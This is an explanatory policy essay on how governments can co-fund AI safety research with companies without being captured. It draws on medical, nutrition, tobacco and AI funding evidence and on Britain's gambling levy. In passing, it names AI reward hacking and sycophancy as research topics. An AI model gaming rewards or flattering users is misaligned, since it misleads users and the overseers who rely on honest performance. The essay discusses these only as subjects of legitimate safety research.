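# Public-private co-funding of AI research: letting companies build on public work without capture

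## What public-private co-funding of AI research is, and what counts as capture

In public-private co-funding of AI research, a government body and one or more companies fund the same research programme, and the government body runs it. That body, the public funder, may be a ministry, a research council or a public institute, and it answers to taxpayers for what the programme does. The companies, or co-funders, may give cash or contribute in kind by providing cloud credits, data, staff time or access to their AI models.

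The UK's Alignment Project is a current example. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, launched it in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In February 2026 AISI announced 60 grants and a total of £27 million in funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several philanthropic funders as backers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI has since said on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

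Grants funded by a company alone are not co-funding. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, one of its own products, to study the safety of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists suggested topics. The company can suggest any topics it likes because no public funder takes part and the programme has no public mandate to depart from.

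### Why markets leave this research short of money

The case for public money starts from the economics of public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) defines a public good as non-rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. Foundational research produces general methods and understanding that many later products and studies can use. Once published, it comes close to being a public good.

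Suppose a method for checking whether a model is concealing something costs €10 million to develop, and each of five companies would gain €4 million from having it. The work is worth doing, because together they would gain €20 million. But no company will fund it alone, because it would spend €10 million to gain €4 million, and each does best if another company pays. Economists call this free-riding. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may provide too little AI safety in general for the same reason, since a company that takes a safety measure bears the cost itself while the benefit spreads well beyond it.

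Companies still have reasons to pay for some research themselves. A company can keep a discovery secret, which makes it a club good (non-rivalrous but excludable). That gives the company a reason to pay for the research, but everyone else goes without the discovery. Some safety work also improves the product. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety and capability research overlap, and a company needs no subsidy to make its model follow instructions better. The shortage should be worst for work that leads to no product, or that pursues an approach none of the leading companies has adopted.

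Another objection is that developers should pay for the safety of their own products, and that calling safety a shared good excuses them from doing so. Blomquist and colleagues partly share this worry. They want broad cooperation on safety without making the leading developers any less accountable. The objection is a decent argument for making companies pay, but a weaker one for letting them pay voluntarily on terms they negotiate.

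### What public bodies want from companies, and what companies want back

In 2024 *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and two colleagues at the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposed a large European laboratory for trustworthy AI, modelled on the particle physics centre CERN. The paper argued for including companies because they have proprietary data, infrastructure and experienced staff that public bodies lack, and because they can turn research into products. Its example is the smartphone, in which Apple combined the internet, GPS and touch screens, all of which grew out of publicly developed technology.

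The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, or roughly €10–12 billion a year. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has a little over €95 billion for seven years, which is under €14 billion a year to cover all fields of science. Juijn and colleagues therefore looked to common borrowing by EU states, or to a pool in which companies would supply much of the capital.

Smaller programmes seek much the same things in smaller amounts. When the Alignment Project opened, CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation and one of its funders, told applicants that Amazon Web Services would provide up to £5 million in cloud credits on top of the grants. Access to models matters too, because the most capable ones belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose systems. British ministers also gave a political reason. Kanishka Narayan, the AI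 minister, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and presented alignment research as a remedy.

Companies write less about what they hope to get in return. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* is one of the fuller statements. The company argues that outside teams can test ideas that fit no single company's plans, and that some of this work would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. Taken at face value, that is a sensible reason to fund outside research, because it gives OpenAI and everyone else more ideas to use.

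The public-good argument also implies that a purely self-interested company would wait for others to pay, because if the programme publishes everything, the company can use the results without contributing. A company that does pay may want more of the research to exist. It may also want a better reputation, an early view of the findings, customers for its cloud service, researchers to hire, or a good working relationship with the officials who will write the rules for its industry. Few of these motives are improper, and a company can have several at once. It is useful for a public funder to establish what each co-funder will get that a company which paid nothing will not.

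### How unequal the budgets are

Public funders negotiate from a weak position, as a comparison of spending suggests. Amazon expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to $740 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). The analyst Charles Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined plans at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The Alignment Project has £27 million, or about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant. The four companies plan to spend roughly 20,000 times as much this year.

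The two sums measure different things, however. Capital spending pays for data centres, chips and other equipment that the companies own for years and, in three of the four cases, rent out to customers, while a research grant pays mostly for people's time. Most of the $740 billion is for AI, according to New York Times reporting cited in the International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, but some of it is not. The £27 million is a single fund that already includes company money, and it is a small part of what governments spend on AI research. The comparison also leaves out what companies spend on internal safety research, so 20,000 to one is not the ratio of private to public effort on safety.

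A contribution can be small for the company that makes it but large for the public programme. Microsoft could pay for the entire Alignment Project with about one five-thousandth of its capital budget for the year. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the project's fund, and nearly half of the £12 million that new partners added in February 2026. A company can therefore join or leave with little effect on its own finances, while the programme has to adjust to the decision.

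### The design problem

Juijn and colleagues recommend that Europe let companies build on public foundational research and "accept their co-funding after rigorous screening". These two policies involve very different commitments for a public funder. To let companies build on research, the funder has to publish the work or license it on reasonable terms, and the companies need no role in running the programme. Apple, for example, could put GPS in its phones without sitting on the committees that funded GPS. When the funder accepts co-funding, it lets a company into the programme itself, where decisions about topics, people and rights are still open.

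CFG warns that profit and the public good can conflict, and that some participating companies might try to trade trustworthiness for speed of development. It recommends that the laboratory's leaders put guardrails in place, but its chapter on partnerships does not specify what those guardrails would be. This leaves open the hard part of the design, which is how a public programme can let companies build on its work without being captured by them.

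### Four forms of capture

A public programme is captured when it is steered towards a co-funder's interests and away from its public purpose. A programme that serves both a company and the public is not captured. Capture can happen without anyone intending it, so good character on all sides is a poor safeguard. Capture can affect the agenda, the findings or the results, or it can work through dependence on the co-funder.

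Capture of the agenda changes what researchers study. In the Alignment Project, the public funder set the scope itself. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The research done under such a scope can still drift. Suppose the co-funders all build one kind of model, and applicants who work on it get computing credits within a week while those who work on other designs wait for months. After a few rounds, hardly anyone proposes the other designs, even though no official has ruled them out.

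Capture of the findings changes what researchers report. Suppose a grantee tests a safeguard that a co-funder already sells and finds that it fails one time in five. The company asks for a month to fix the fault before publication, which is reasonable if attackers could exploit it. Then it asks for a gentler abstract. If the researcher agrees, or omits the failure rate without being asked because the next grant is due, readers learn less than they should from publicly funded research.

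A company can capture the results of research even when the research is sound and the paper is published in full. The harm then comes from restrictions on who may use the work. Suppose a programme produces a method for detecting deception in AI models and gives one co-funder exclusive rights to it in return for its contribution. Rivals could not then use the method on their own models. CFG expected its laboratory to license its releases and sell access to its closed models, so the licence terms would determine whether companies in general, or only favoured ones, could build on the work.

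Dependence means the programme cannot continue without the company. Juijn and colleagues warned that a European laboratory which rented its chips from foreign cloud providers would take on this risk, at a time when Europe already relied on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for its cloud infrastructure. The Amazon credits in the Alignment Project were worth up to a third of its original £15 million. If a programme's experiments run on one company's machines and that company leaves, the public funder must find new money and its grantees may have to rebuild their work elsewhere. Even if dependence never distorts a study, the company may later ask for a say over topics, wording or licences, and the public funder could not refuse without putting the programme at risk.

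Much company influence is legitimate, and a programme that shut all of it out would do worse research. For example, if an engineer at a frontier developer knows that the questions in a planned test have leaked into the training data, a high score would prove nothing, and the public funder should change the test. This influence is acceptable because an expert with no stake can check the claim, and because the claim would be just as good a reason to change the test if it came from a company that had paid nothing. A request that succeeds only because of who makes it meets neither condition.

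Real cases are often harder to classify. OpenAI describes a division of labour in which frontier developers do the alignment research that needs the newest models and large amounts of computing power, while independent researchers explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This largely matches what each group can do today, but outsiders struggle with the first kind of work partly because companies decide who gets access to the models. A public funder that built its agenda on this division would leave companies to run the studies most likely to produce unwelcome findings about their own products. OpenAI also says that its grant does not influence how the Alignment Project selects proposals, and that the money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. That makes interference in the first round less likely, though it is the company's own account.

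Companies can influence a project through people as well as money. The AI Security Institute lists expert advisers to guide the project's direction and research focus. One of them, in an entry still marked as unconfirmed, is a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, though Google is not among the project's named backers. Such a tie is a reason to disclose it and to know which decisions the adviser takes part in, but it does not prove capture. An advisory board without any such ties would probably know less about how companies build their systems.

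### Why safety research is a special case

In most industrial research, a co-funder wants accurate results. An aircraft maker that helps pay for research on a lighter alloy needs to know whether the alloy cracks, because it plans to build wings from it. A frontier developer has the same interest in learning whether an alignment method works. Its interests differ from the public's when a study finds that a model already on sale is dangerous, or that the model is safe only with a measure that doubles the cost of running it. The argument of Blomquist and colleagues applies more strongly here, since the company would pay for the measure and others would get most of the benefit.

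Co-funders have a further reason to care about a study's conclusion, apart from its scientific value, when the study could influence regulation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government ministry, tests the capabilities of advanced models and works with other governments to shape policy. It also runs a fund to which several of the companies that make or host such models contribute. A finding from work AISI supports could become evidence for a rule that binds a co-funder, and the rule might cost that company far more than it contributed to the fund.

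The companies also control what researchers study. A metallurgist can buy a sample of an alloy and test it in any laboratory, while a researcher who needs to look inside a closed model has to ask its maker. Juijn and colleagues touched on this when they proposed a unit within their laboratory to collect reports of AI risks and incidents. They wanted it to be independent of regulators so that companies would have less reason to withhold information. That might well bring in more reports, but it doesn't protect the unit from a company that pays part of its budget and would rather a report not be published.

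## What is known about how company money changes research

The best evidence on how company money changes research comes from medicine, where companies have paid for studies of their own products for decades. Economists have also measured what happens in universities when public funding falls and private money replaces some of it. The evidence on AI is newer and more limited, and consists mostly of counts of topics, authors and citations.

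### Drug and device trials

Most reports of clinical trials state who paid, so researchers can sort trials by funder and compare the results. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s. The main synthesis is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017 for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that together compare more than 8,000 trials.

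Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results, meaning that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on efficacy as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, which gave a risk ratio of 1.37. The interval was 0.64 to 2.93, so we can't tell from them whether sponsorship makes any difference.

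Careless methods don't explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference in the risk of bias from how trials randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks on trial quality miss an industry bias.

Some of it probably comes from the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Even a well-run trial of this kind may not show whether the drug is better than a rival's. How the results are written up also matters. In six papers with data on this, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their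 results less often than those of other studies did (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

The size of the effect varies a lot between fields. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, five of which found a link between company funding and positive results. Only two of the 11 searched for trials systematically, and neither found a link.

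Estimates of the link between industry funding and favourable findings in nutrition research range from very small to very large. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discussed an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, in which the odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. If half of independent papers were favourable, that would mean 80 to 89% of manufacturer-funded papers were. But *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites another analysis, by Rao, in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than the rest, and research on grains accounted for most of that difference.

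These figures mostly concern tests of products. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that much less is known about basic science, and that the little evidence there is isn't reassuring. For a public funder of AI research, the medical evidence is therefore more relevant to some projects than others. A study of whether a co-funder's safeguard works is a lot like a drug trial. But a risk ratio from drug trials is of little use in judging a theoretical study of how to specify a goal for an AI system, because such a study has no product to favour.

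### Research agendas

Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney searched all fields for evidence that company sponsorship affects which questions researchers study, and found 36 studies. Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion* reported that 19 of them showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes and activities it can sell. For example, Fabbri said, medical companies tend to fund work on drugs and devices that could earn a lot, and food companies typically fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets.

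Another seven of the 36 studies drew on internal company documents. These come closest to showing intent, because the documents show companies promoting research topics that supported their positions on policy and in legal disputes. The remaining ten relied on surveys and interviews with researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their choice of topics.

A research agenda can be biased even if every study in it is sound. Fabbri and colleagues also examined projects sponsored by the food industry. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of these projects dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food. Inactivity does cause ill health, and each of the projects on it may have been worth doing. But a health ministry that relied on this research would learn a lot about exercise and little about processed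 food.

Outsiders can seldom prove that a company intended such a result. They could with tobacco because millions of pages of internal documents became public. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* says those documents made it possible to examine how the companies developed and presented research to suit their lobbying. The paper argues that journals should require disclosure of what a sponsor did in a study as well as what it paid.

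Researchers disagree about whether company ties skew the direction of whole academic fields. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes studies on both sides and points to weaknesses they share. Many rely on researchers' own reports of whether money has influenced their choices, and researchers may not notice that influence or may discount it. The studies also look at people with direct links to companies, so they miss any effect on colleagues without such links who follow topics that have become popular.

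### When private money replaces public money

In 2004 the US government cut its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's spending on university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were paying for more university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens to researchers after federal cuts.

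The study linked grant records from 22 American universities for 2001 to 2017 to tax records, patents and publications. Its main sample had about 18,000 people, including professors, students and support staff. It identified narrow fields in which federal funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40%, then compared people already working in those fields with people in fields that had no such cut, before and after the drop. The cuts came from congressional budget decisions and showed no relation to the characteristics of individual researchers, so the study provides much better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of sponsored and unsponsored trials.

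After a cut, a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by about 80% of the average rate. Publications fell by about 15%, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more cited. The chance of being named an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents had fewer citations and narrower uses. Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, while private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any.

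Babina and colleagues think the terms attached to the money best explain why there were fewer papers and more patents. Federal grants typically claim no property rights in the results, so researchers can publish an idea or build a company on it. Contracts with companies tend to give the sponsor broad rights. More than 40% of the patents that ended up with private firms went to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance. A shortage of money alone could explain fewer papers, but hardly more patents. A move from basic to applied work could explain the patents, but then one would expect more start-ups as well.

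An earlier version of the paper, *The Color of Money* by Babina, He and colleagues, also tracked researchers' careers. Those who got a larger share of their funding from the federal government were more likely to start a high-tech company or stay in academia, and less likely to join an established firm.

This work measures what happens when a government cuts funding, which is its main limitation for someone designing a co-funded programme. Company money might have a much weaker effect when it is added to a public budget that has not been cut. The publication figures also come from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, so they may not hold for computer science. The finding about contracts is easier to apply to co-funding, since a public funder that provides much of the money can set the terms on which everyone takes part.

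### AI research

The AI studies described below measure which topics companies publish on, how often papers list company funding or staff, and who cites the work. No study described below tests whether company-funded AI papers reach conclusions more favorable to the company.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined the topics of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the study credited each with its share.

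They found that company safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Academics had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and failures, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. About 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers covered any of these areas. The table gives their paper counts and rates calculated from them.

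| Area | Academic papers | Company papers | Academic, per 1,000 papers | Company, per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
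| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish relatively little on medicine, misinformation and finance, but write about accuracy at twice the academic rate, which makes sense because a model that invents fewer facts is a better product. Relative to their output, universities published no more than companies on persuasion and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users). These findings support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that companies severely neglect the risks of AI systems already in use. The counts are also small, depend on keyword searches, and describe what companies' own employees publish, which may differ from what those companies would fund in a university.

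Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied direct funding in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, taking funders' names from the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry funded less than 1% of papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers passed the study's threshold for high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work and leaned slightly toward citing other industry-funded papers.

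Funding acknowledgements miss much of companies' involvement in research. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted authors' employers instead. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 more than one in three did. Most of the papers with a company author also had university authors. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry had funded about 11% of language-processing papers between 2018 and 2022. The two studies cover different sets of papers, but most of the difference probably comes from what they count, since a company can put its staff on a paper without giving the project a grant.

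Such a tie is a conflict of interest only in a formal sense. Bosten and Kleinberg define a conflict of interest as an interest that could make someone's judgement less reliable, and they stress that having one doesn't mean acting on it. They recommend that the field's main association require authors to declare such interests when they submit a paper, which the association did not do at the time.

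The literature on AI relies heavily on older industries for accounts of how influence might work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) revives a comparison between technology companies and tobacco companies that Abdalla and Abdalla drew in 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla likened NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, to an imagined health policy conference of more than 10,000 people, funded largely by the tobacco industry, which also funded many of the speakers. They also reported that a large majority of the computer science academics they studied had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one.

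The tobacco case shows that an industry can use research funding to delay regulation, but not that AI companies are doing so. Historians of tobacco could read the companies' own plans, whereas people who study AI funding have mostly had to work from author lists and acknowledgements. Still, the comparison is a good reason to insist on disclosure. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. According to a later note, several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not name them.

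*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways companies can influence research without faking anything. They can publish only the internal studies that turn out well, or choose study designs unlikely to detect harm. They can also fund academics whose views already suit them, or pay for research into other causes of a problem linked to their products, as Coca-Cola did with research on exercise and obesity.

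One example concerns statistical thresholds. Meta's researchers studied the benefits of its platform for well-being and counted results with a p-value below 0.1, a lenient standard for ruling out chance. A separate collaboration studied the platform's possible harms in the 2020 US election and found a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who stopped using it, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value to 0.076. The researchers therefore treated the result as not significant, though it would have counted under the threshold used in the well-being study.

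This illustrates how much depends on choices readers rarely notice, but it is weak evidence of bias. Researchers who test many outcomes should correct for the number of tests, and the stricter standard may have been the right one for the election study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues selected their cases to support an argument, so their article can't be used to estimate how common such differences are.

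### Selection without corruption

Company money can change what a field appears to show even if every researcher in it is honest. Holman and Bruner argue this in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, using cases from the history of medicine and a formal model. The effect depends on researchers using different methods and on the research system rewarding success. A company then only has to fund the researchers whose methods tend to give results it likes.

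Suppose 100 research groups each publish one study a year on whether a product is safe. Fifty use a method that favours the product 70% of the time, and the other fifty use one that favours it 30% of the time. In a normal year, the first fifty produce 35 favourable studies and the others 15, so half of the 100 studies favour the product.

Now a company gives the first fifty groups enough money to double their output. They publish 100 studies, of which 70 are favourable. The other groups still publish 50, of which 15 are favourable. In total, 85 of the 150 studies are favourable, or about 57%. Nobody changed a result, and the company didn't have to ask anyone to. It may have chosen those groups without thinking about results, because its scientists sincerely thought the first method was better.

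The same example shows why the medical evidence is hard to interpret. Suppose the company paid for the 50 extra studies. Of those, 70% favour the product, compared with 50% of the 100 studies it didn't pay for. That gives a risk ratio of 1.4, slightly above the figures that Lundh and colleagues found. The example's rates are made up, so the similarity proves nothing about drug trials, but it does mean that a ratio of that size could arise without any misconduct.

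Selection can also keep affecting research after the company leaves. Suppose a public funder then divides its grants according to how many papers each group has published. The first fifty groups have published two-thirds of the papers, so they receive two-thirds of the money. If each group's output is proportional to its funding, the share of favourable studies stays at 57%, even though all the money is now public. Holman and Bruner discuss independent funding as a remedy that may only seem to restore balance, and this is one way it could fail. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that researchers with company support may rise to senior positions, where their methods gain further prestige.

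The arithmetic doesn't show which method is right. If the first is more accurate, the company has improved the evidence, and a funder that insisted on an equal split would make it worse. But a company that chooses methods by the results they give has no particular reason to choose the accurate one. To detect this problem, a public funder has to look at the range of methods across everything it funds, and at how well each one performs once the true answer is known. Checking individual papers for misconduct won't reveal the problem, because there is no misconduct to find.

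### How far the evidence supports influence

Apart from the work of Babina and colleagues and the studies based on company documents, nearly all of these findings are associations. Company money can accompany favourable results for reasons other than influence. For example, a drug maker abandons many candidates before it pays for a large trial, so the drugs that reach that stage may be better than average. That could explain some of the difference in efficacy results, but it doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored papers fit their own results less well.

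Companies may also choose better research groups, which would plausibly explain the citation figures that Gnewuch and Ruas report, especially since papers with public or charitable funding also did better than unfunded ones. Funders of every kind look for strong applicants, and grants pay for the time and equipment that ambitious work needs. A more informative study would follow the same researchers before and after they took company money. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a similar study, comparing authors' publications before and after they join a company.

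The topic gaps have other possible explanations. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why safety and ethics researchers so seldom run studies with human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers, about 71% of them in academia, and interviewed 17. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers also tended to place less value on such studies. Gaps like these could easily exist in a field with no company funding. Strauss and colleagues themselves give two explanations for the topics that companies favour: commercial incentives and a long-standing concern with existential risk, which several academic centres share.

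Companies' control of the newest models would also give them a large share of the research on those models, whatever their motives. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a wider shift of data, computing power and skilled staff from universities to private laboratories. Influence is still a worry, because a researcher who needs a company's model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

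Companies have done a lot of the useful work, which is the best reply to the critics. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Anthropic has published on sycophancy and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Both are faults that its own products might have. A funder that refused all company ideas would have missed some of the field's most influential research.

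Citations don't measure accuracy, however, and Strauss and colleagues note that companies often build on concepts that academics developed first. A company can also start a valuable line of research but leave out questions that would embarrass it. This suggests that public funders should take companies' research ideas seriously but expect them to be incomplete. Funders have more reason for caution when a project tests a co-funder's own product, because that most resembles the medical trials.

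There is very little evidence about research that public bodies and companies fund together. The drinks analysis that Katan discussed covered 35 intervention studies. Industry alone paid for 16, and none of those reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did. Those 19 include studies with no industry money at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether mixed funding protects against bias. Bosten and Kleinberg cite research on Italian academics by Muscio and colleagues, who found that research output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. That finding is about output rather than bias, so a public funder can't use it to decide how large a company's share may safely be.

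## Deciding whether to take company money, and how much

### What the contribution adds

When a company offers money to a public research programme, the funder should first ask what the company would otherwise do with it. Evaluators use the word additionality for research that happens only because of a partnership. Suppose a frontier developer offers £20 million over four years and already gives universities £3 million a year for similar work. If it ends those grants when the partnership starts, £12 million of the £20 million would have reached researchers anyway, and the partnership adds only £8 million. The other £12 million pays for no extra research, though the public funder gains control of it, which may be worth having.

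Public money needs the same test of whether it adds research. If a ministry funds its share by cutting another AI programme, it only shifts research from one programme to another. A finance ministry may also treat a company's gift as a reason to spend less, much as the US government did with university computer science in 2004.

Nobody can observe what a company would have done otherwise, so the funder must rely on indirect evidence. It can ask whether the company had already budgeted for the proposed work and how much it has spent on outside research in recent years. It can also check which projects the company's money would pay for, which are those ranked just below the point where the public budget runs out. The contribution adds something if reviewers would be sorry to lose those projects. If they are weak, the programme lacks good applicants, and more money from any source will do little.

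Cash is often the least distinctive thing a company can offer, because £1 million from a company buys the same things as £1 million from anyone else. A few months of access to an unreleased model may allow a study that no public budget could buy. A funder could therefore sensibly turn down a large cheque and accept a small contribution in kind.

### Funding the work without company money

A government can pay for the whole programme. ARIA, a British public research agency, announced a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. That is more than twice what the Alignment Project has raised from all its backers. At this scale, a few million pounds from a company would save the taxpayer very little, so a public funder would need another reason to accept the money.

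The argument changes when the programme is as large as CFG's proposed European laboratory. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) expect the EU, member countries and private companies all to contribute. They also list licence fees, rent from computing capacity and industry money for specific programmes as sources of income. These sources carry different risks. A customer that rents spare computing power has no claim on the research, but a company that pays for a specific programme influences whether that programme exists.

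Full public funding also has weaknesses. A new government can cancel the programme, and public money can't make a company open up a closed model. Taxpayers also pay for work that developers arguably owe the public.

Philanthropic foundations can fill part of the gap, and most have no AI product to sell. But they have less money than their reputation in the field suggests. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of technical alignment research, spent about $12 million on it in 2024, according to an estimate by Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project, by comparison, opened with $20 million.

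Relying on one foundation is also risky. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety laboratory, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a figure that comes from a tax filing. The article also estimates that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provides 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety. This estimate is less reliable because the article gives $336 million as both the foundation's AI safety grants since 2017 and its grants to all causes since 2011.

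Philanthropic money isn't always separate from the companies either. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The newsletter found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced any grant. Still, a foundation whose money comes from shares in an AI company has a stake in that company's success, so a public funder should ask philanthropic donors about their holdings too.

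A company can also give researchers access to its models without giving them money. This provides something the state can't buy elsewhere and avoids company funding, though the researchers still depend on the company for access. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models before release, has sought donors outside the field's usual network, but it has acknowledged that no law obliges companies to give it the access it needs. A company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next. Public funding combined with guaranteed access is probably the best arrangement for studies of a company's own product, where company money is most worrying.

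The remaining alternative is to charge the whole industry a compulsory levy and have a public body spend the money. This deals directly with free-riding, and companies can't withdraw the money when a finding is unwelcome. Britain recently replaced the gambling industry's voluntary contributions with a levy and set aside a share for research.

### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator, required licensed operators to give money each year to organisations working on gambling harm, but it had no power to set the amount. The UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) reports that contributions varied widely and that the four largest operators supplied most of the money. The government said it was ending this system mainly because many operators did not pay their fair share and because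 people believed the industry had improper influence over where the money went. The document doesn't try to prove that influence, but the government thought the perception alone was damaging trust in services and the quality of research.

*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* (UK government, 2025) took effect on 6 April 2025. Ministers did not need a new act of Parliament because the Gambling Act 2005 already allowed them to impose a levy. Operators pay a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus their winnings. The rate is 1.1% for online operators, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, and 0.2% or 0.1% for most others.

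The government wanted £90–100 million a year and raised its proposed rates slightly after calculating that they would bring in only £84 million. It based this target on the cost of comparable services in other areas of health, because it lacked the evidence to work out what gambling harm costs or how much each project would reduce that harm. The first year brought in just under £120 million, subject to final checks, according to a ministerial statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2025).

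Most of that money appears to be additional. The government expected £90–100 million to be about double what operators were giving voluntarily, which implies they were giving £45–50 million. Assuming they would have kept giving that much without the levy, it added £70–75 million in its first year.

The Gambling Commission collects the money, but ministers decide how to divide it. Half goes to health bodies in England, Scotland and Wales for treatment, and 30% goes to public bodies for prevention. The remaining 20% is for research, most of it through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. The UK government promised in a press release that the industry would have "no say" over spending. Ministers plan to review the whole system, including the shares, by 2030.

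For 2025–26 the research share came to £22.1 million, according to UKRI's *UK's largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. UKRI and the Commission have used it for 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, a new research centre, 19 research partnerships and four policy fellowships. According to UKRI's *Gambling harms research and innovation partnerships*, the partnerships have until April 2027 to plan and find collaborators, and the best can then receive up to £5 million each for research that starts that September. The levy has therefore raised money and got it to researchers, but it is too soon to know whether the research will be better, or less favourable to the industry, than earlier research.

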